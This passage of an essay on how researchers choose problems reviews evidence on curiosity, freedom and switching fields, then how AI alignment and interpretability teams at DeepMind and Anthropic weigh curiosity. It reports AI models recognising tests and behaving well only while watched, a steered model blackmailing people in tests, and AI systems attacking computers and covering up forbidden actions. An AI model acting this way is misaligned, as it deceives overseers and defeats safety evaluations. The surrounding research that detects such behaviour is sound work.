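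In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Sauermann and Cohen used survey data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates. They compared how important respondents said job benefits such as salary, security and intellectual challenge were to them with how many patents each respondent applied for. People who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence tended to apply for more patents, while those who cared more about job security tended to apply for fewer. People who worked longer hours also applied for more patents, but hours explained little of the link between motives and patenting, so those who liked a challenge seem to have worked differently and not just longer. A 2008 version of the paper also found significant effects of motives in a sample of over 11,000.

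Scientists with a stronger desire for money also tended to have more patents. This fits poorly with Graham's call for a disinterested obsession. At least in industry, wanting to be paid well doesn't seem to make scientists' work worse.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to Innovate* used the findings to advise managers to hire people who want intellectual challenge, not job security. This is reasonable hiring advice, but it does not help much with choosing problems. A taste for challenge is a general trait, and someone who has it might be equally happy with a hard problem from Hamming's list. The survey had no question about whether respondents were fascinated by the particular problem they were working on. Causation is also uncertain, since success at inventing may give people a taste for challenge. And patent counts include many patents that nobody ever uses.

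*Fire in the Belly?* (Sauermann, 2017) used data on more than 10,000 American research and development employees to compare start-ups with established firms. Start-up employees patented more, and their motives, most importantly a greater willingness to bear risk, explained part of the difference. If curious people also tend to take risks, curiosity may look more productive than it is.

Comparing the same scientists on problems that fascinate them and problems that do not would settle the matter. Without that comparison, the multiplier is a guess. A person's interests also may not be fixed. In *Implicit Theories of Interest* (2018), Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Greg Walton found that students who believed people develop their interests were more open to subjects outside their own, and kept more of a new interest when the material became difficult. A researcher bored by an important problem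 may therefore have some reason to give it a few months, though the evidence comes from short experiments with students rather than studies of careers.

### Whether freedom to explore produces better work

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses people rather than projects. It appoints them for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Standard NIH grants pay for a project the scientist described in advance, run for shorter periods and are harder to renew after a failure.

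The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but had no Hughes appointment. Azoulay and his co-authors weighted the second group so that its record resembled that of the Hughes scientists before their appointment, and then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Hughes scientists also moved into newer topics.

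They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that, after adjusting for age, were cited less than the least-cited work from before their appointment. If freedom leads people to take bigger risks, one would expect both more hits and more failures. The result also fits Graham's view that following curiosity is a gamble, though in this case the gamble succeeded on average.

Besides more freedom, Hughes scientists had more money, longer support and the prestige of the appointment, any of which could have raised their citations. The institute's judges may also have noticed promise that did not show in the scientists' publication records. The study compares freedom with close supervision, not curiosity with importance, because a scientist with complete freedom can use it to pursue the most important problem in the field.

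In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked academic researchers about hypothetical grants whose length and size varied randomly. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects on research strategy were generally small. Researchers much preferred more money to more time. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than published papers, but they suggest that freedom may explain less of the Hughes result than it first appears to.

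Exploration may also need to stop at some point. Lu Liu and colleagues (2021) studied what comes before a "hot streak", a run of unusually successful work, in the careers of artists, film directors and about 20,000 scientists. Before a streak, people tended to try a variety of topics or styles and then concentrate on one. Neither exploring nor concentrating alone was associated with a hot streak. Lehman and Stanley's robots only had to explore, because the experiment ended when one of them reached the goal, but a scientist who finds something good still has to develop it. The study covers only careers with enough of a record to analyze, so it may leave out people who explored, concentrated on the wrong thing and gave up.

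### What it costs to move

A researcher who decides that another problem matters more usually has to leave behind some expertise. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues (2025) measured the cost in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using about 26 million papers and a separate collection of patents. They listed the journals that each paper cited, and compared the mix with the journals that the same author had cited in earlier work. If the vectors $R_{\text{new}}$ and $R_{\text{old}}$ record how often each journal appears, the size of the pivot is

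$$
\phi = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{new}} \cdot R_{\text{old}}}{\lVert R_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert R_{\text{old}} \rVert}
$$

Hill and colleagues measured pivots on a scale from 0, where a paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work, to 1, where it cites none of those journals. They counted a paper as a hit if it ranked among the most-cited 5 per cent for its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those with the largest. This gap has grown over the past five decades and appears across fields and career stages.

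The pandemic tested whether the penalty also applies when scientists move to an obviously important problem. Many scientists with no background in coronaviruses turned to COVID-19 in 2020, often from very different subjects. They benefited from the move because COVID-19 papers attracted unusually many citations, but those whose previous work was most distant still did worse than those who had already worked on something close. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty among scientists who had to change direction because other people's findings they had relied on were retracted. These cases make it less likely that the penalty merely reflects weak or restless scientists choosing to move.

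Citations may still exaggerate the pivot penalty, since readers in a field may overlook a newcomer's good work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed a working-paper version, praises the data but criticizes the paper for not exploring the benefits of pivoting enough. It also suggests that the timing of rewards might explain some of the pattern, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. A scientist who stays in a new area builds up a record there, and later papers no longer count as large pivots. The penalty could therefore fall mostly on the first papers after a move, which would make the move easier to justify for 20 years of work than for two.

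Scientists seem to know that it is hard to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied how they respond when the NIH offers money for research on particular topics, and found that shifting someone's work even slightly takes a lot of funding. He also found that these offers may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

### When these effects would reverse a choice

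The loss of output from switching problems is the effect most likely to overturn a choice made on importance alone. In the earlier example, a typical researcher did five times as much good on problem A as on problem B. Suppose someone already works on B, and moving to A would reduce her output by a factor of about 3.4, as much as the largest pivots reduce the chance of a hit. She would still do about one and a half times as much good on A. If her fascination with B also made her 50% more productive there, she would do about as much good on either problem.

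Uncertainty about importance makes it easier to reverse the choice. Suppose problem A is forecast to be worth 20 units and B 4, but there is an even chance that the forecast has no predictive value and both are worth 12. The expected values are then 16 and 8. A's advantage shrinks from fivefold to twofold, and the pivot penalty alone is more than enough to keep a researcher on B. This holds only while the penalty lasts, and a student with no expertise to lose would not face it.

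Freedom to explore can help with either problem, so it would affect the choice only if one problem came with a Hughes-style appointment and the other with an ordinary grant. Azoulay and his co-authors found that output of the most-cited papers roughly doubled, but even that would not make up for a reliable fivefold difference in importance. If one problem really were a hundred times as important as the other, no effect in these studies would come close to reversing the choice.

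## How AI alignment researchers weigh the two

Many alignment researchers chose their field for its importance, because they think advanced AI threatens people's survival. They still have to choose which questions to work on within it, and some defend curiosity as a guide even though they believe they face a deadline.

### Why urgent work might need curiosity

In 2018 two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, finished a series of essays on "embedded agency". A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to model itself too, whereas textbook theories of rational choice treat the chooser as outside the world, like someone playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski could not explain how such a machine would weigh its options or break a problem into parts. In the closing essay, *Embedded Curiosities*, they write that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for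 working on these puzzles. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts.

Garrabrant and Demski recommend curiosity "at times", as a counterweight to thinking about impact, because they think it corrects a bias. In their view, people who think only about a practical goal want firm answers soon, so they tend to rely on whatever shaky premises they have to hand. Curious people look for the places where their own picture of the world makes no sense, and recheck their assumptions there.

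They also say they mostly don't try to connect each puzzle to a particular way AI could fail. That is reasonable for basic research, but it makes progress hard to judge.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, argues more broadly in the essay *Please Don't Throw Your Mind Away* that people learn what is worth thinking about through playful thinking, which follows an idea for its own sake, and that urgency leaves less room for it. Benson-Tilsen considers it a mistake to stop thinking about things that fascinate you because you cannot see how they help, but accepts that the urgency of alignment can be a reason to give up a two-year surfing holiday.

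Readers of the essay described how this happens to them. One said they immediately ask whether each new idea serves the goal, reject nearly all of them, and trim the rest until they sound useful. Another pointed out that good ideas also look unpromising at first and may need days of work before anyone can tell they are good, which is close to Graham's claim about promising paths. A sceptical reader found it convenient that the essay's examples of play were mostly mathematics and physics, when most people would sooner dance or play sport. Benson-Tilsen replied that the essay was about playful thinking, not fun in general. All of this is personal testimony, and people whose playful months produced nothing have less reason to comment.

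### DeepMind's rules for curiosity

Mechanistic interpretability uses a model's internals, meaning its learned weights and the numbers it computes as it runs, to understand or explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team would instead work directly on problems that stand between today's AI and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, using whatever method worked.

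Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$
x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0
$$

Researchers hoped that each direction would represent one recognisable concept, so that a few non-zero $f_i$ would show which concepts the model was using. They judged an autoencoder by how closely $\hat{x}$ matched $x$ for a given number of non-zero entries.

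The DeepMind team found designs that scored better on this measure, but nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what the tool could do. A perfect match would have been very valuable, but it was unattainable. The team learned far more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows any facts about a person. The team concluded that this strength did not justify the effort the field was spending on them.

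The DeepMind team had followed a score that could improve without bringing it any closer to its goal, as Lehman and Stanley's goal-seeking robots had. It proposed choosing a better score, starting from a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to improve the world. The researcher picks a stepping stone along that chain, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal.

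For example, developers want to know whether future models are safe, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. The North Star is to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become better at spotting them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

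A proxy task can also mislead. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but miss a careful liar. The team tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, asks when and how they should look, and who should do it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work aimed at understanding loses out to whatever beats simpler methods on the measured task. DeepMind had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to uncover it.

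The team still regards curiosity as a powerful source of ideas, but it has rules meant to keep exploratory projects from turning into absorbing tangents. It wants exploration to start in a "robustly useful setting", where discoveries would probably matter under several theories of change. Examples include models that reason at length before answering and deployed models that deceive users. Toy models, tiny language models and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, do not qualify, because their quirks may not carry over to leading systems. MIRI had taken nearly the opposite approach, simplifying its problems as far as it could.

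One reader objected that today's models may be a poor guide to later ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. The reader argued that a smarter model will probably recognize this technique, and that only an artificial set-up can show what happens then. The reader later largely agreed with the team that real models are better for free exploration and artificial ones for narrow tests.

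The DeepMind team also limits the time spent on exploration, aiming for two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow. Researchers may follow their curiosity during that time, but every few days they should stop and ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that their findings make possible. If they cannot find one, they either extend the period once, for another fixed term, or drop the project. The team believes that researchers more often persist too long than give up too early. It gives no figures for this, though it can point to its own year of work on sparse autoencoders as an example.

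A project on what reasoning training teaches a model shows the rules at work. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a base model with a version that had gone through further training to reason step by step. They took text written by the reasoning model and measured at each word how differently the two models would have continued. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $w$, a word or part of a word:

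$$
D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}
$$

The models agreed almost everywhere. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" and had the base model continue, it corrected itself fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so.

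The researchers built a hybrid to test the guess. The base model wrote the text, the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, and a steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have set this task at the start, since it depends on the discovery about "Wait". DeepMind allows researchers to choose the test afterwards, which makes it easier to pass, so the test is useful evidence only if a wrong idea would probably have failed it. This test meets that standard fairly well, because a base model that could not already backtrack would have gained little from a signal for when to do it.

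### Exploring first and testing at the end

Lindsey's team works more loosely. It takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

The Sonnet 4.5 work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they tried it, the model blackmailed people more often in the tests. DeepMind uses the project to illustrate a chain running from theory of change to proxy task, but the researchers had not started from that chain. The case is therefore better evidence for ending with an objective test than for beginning with one. It also shows how a target can mislead researchers. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it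 blackmail anyone, so the team had to keep exploring. If the team had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, the final figure would have been little evidence of how the model really behaves.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the model's internal states for different characters varied mainly in how much they resembled the assistant. The team could then test, for example, whether keeping the model near the assistant end of that range would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might well have ended this project before it found anything.

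Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team is unusually good at this, but gives two reasons why most people should not copy it. First, the five-person team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model and has access to private training data, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Outsiders cannot easily get that access. Second, the team has excellent research taste. Outsiders may find it hard to know whether they have it too, given how little the safety researchers in the study by Baig, Joren and Benton agreed at first.

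The DeepMind team's general argument for more pragmatism is that many interpretability researchers prefer undirected work, so the field will probably have too much of it, and one more person would usually do more good on a practical problem. This is the neglectedness argument again, and it stops applying once enough people have moved to practical problems. The team concedes that the greatest discoveries may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They also find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

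Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to the post with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, which were practical and changed people's lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a spyglass and used it to show the Venetian senate ships still too far away to see by eye. The senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the spyglass at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI now offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

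A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed, changed the text, and added that some questions are more important than others. On this account, Galileo seems to have worked much as Hamming advised, since he already had an important problem in mind when a way to attack it turned up. He also owed his telescope to a practical trade.

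### The argument over theories of change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more fundamental objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that brings benefits within ten years steers people away from important science. He wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world while considering only plans that would work within a decade.

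The examples share the weakness of all arguments based on great scientists, and neither man was trying to prevent a disaster. Ngo's positive proposal does not depend on them. He distinguishes engineering, which makes models somewhat better behaved, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, people will know in advance that a system is safe. He thinks engineering might also reduce the risk, but only with luck. He considers mechanistic interpretability and the theory of agents almost the only robustly good parts of AI safety.

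Rohin Shah, whose discussions with the DeepMind team had helped shape its views, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. He counts much ordinary academic science among them. Any single step could backfire, he said, but so could almost any action, and he expects such work together to reduce the risk substantially. He was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Shah argued that if the outcome is still open, there should be many ordinary ways to improve it.

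Much therefore depends on whether many partial safeguards together provide protection. If they do, DeepMind's proxy tasks are a sensible way to choose among them. If a sufficiently capable system would get past all of them at once, adding more helps little, and Ngo's bet on deep understanding looks better even if it is unlikely to succeed. Neither man offered evidence that would settle this.

Another commenter accepted that curiosity leads to breakthroughs but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until commercial incentives took over, so it helped to create the danger. The commenter had mostly followed curiosity too, and suspected that even some of those interests, such as early cryptocurrency, had done more harm than good. The commenter also warned that safety researchers who do not think strategically could make matters worse.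 The usual case for curiosity does not address this objection, because it is about finding things that matter to a science, and such discoveries can still be bad for the world.

Ngo answered that the early AI researchers were trying to understand the mind, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue measurable performance with ever larger networks. On this account, the danger came from following metrics. He admitted that such stories are easy to fit to the past, and suggested checking whether researchers once avoided deep learning because it explained so little about thinking. He suspected that they had, but had not looked it up.

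The commenter doubted that curiosity or any other virtue could produce good strategy in a world that changes this fast, and thought it would take deliberate reasoning about consequences. Ngo asked for cases where such reasoning had gone well. The commenter named nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on policy, among others, but conceded that people are very bad at such reasoning. Ngo replied that this supported his view, because people should prefer strategies that rely less on what they are bad at. This is a fair reason to distrust long theories of change, but it does not show that following curiosity is safer.

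### Where the bets stood in late 2026

A year later Lindsey's team had also moved towards work with more immediate uses. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their written reasoning will miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, and researchers can still explore freely within a project that has a nearer deadline.

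Meanwhile, the long-term programme received unexpected encouragement from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The accepted explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together and has to be untangled before anyone can read it. Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence.

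Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example in an early image-recognition model. He later returned to that model and attributed most of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons to ordinary design faults. After standard improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in a modern language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but warns that the figure depends on how "one function" is defined.

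If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were largely a solution to a misdiagnosed problem. DeepMind's proxy tasks had already shown that they worked poorly, but could not show why. Cammarata reached his explanation by rechecking a premise, the habit that Garrabrant and Demski had hoped curiosity would encourage. The work took him many months and began with an old image model, whereas DeepMind advises people to explore on leading systems.

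Other researchers disagree about how much he has shown. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, since someone can know every part of a model without understanding how the parts work together.

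*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested the idea on one language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that would make the neuron fire from random text. Agents make it much easier to check a hunch about neurons across a whole network.

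Results from a single model may not generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Within each family of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation may be too big to follow. The test did not address Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

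In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported results that fit his view. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* then tests neurons on practical safety tasks, the kind of check DeepMind wants. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only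 to hide it.
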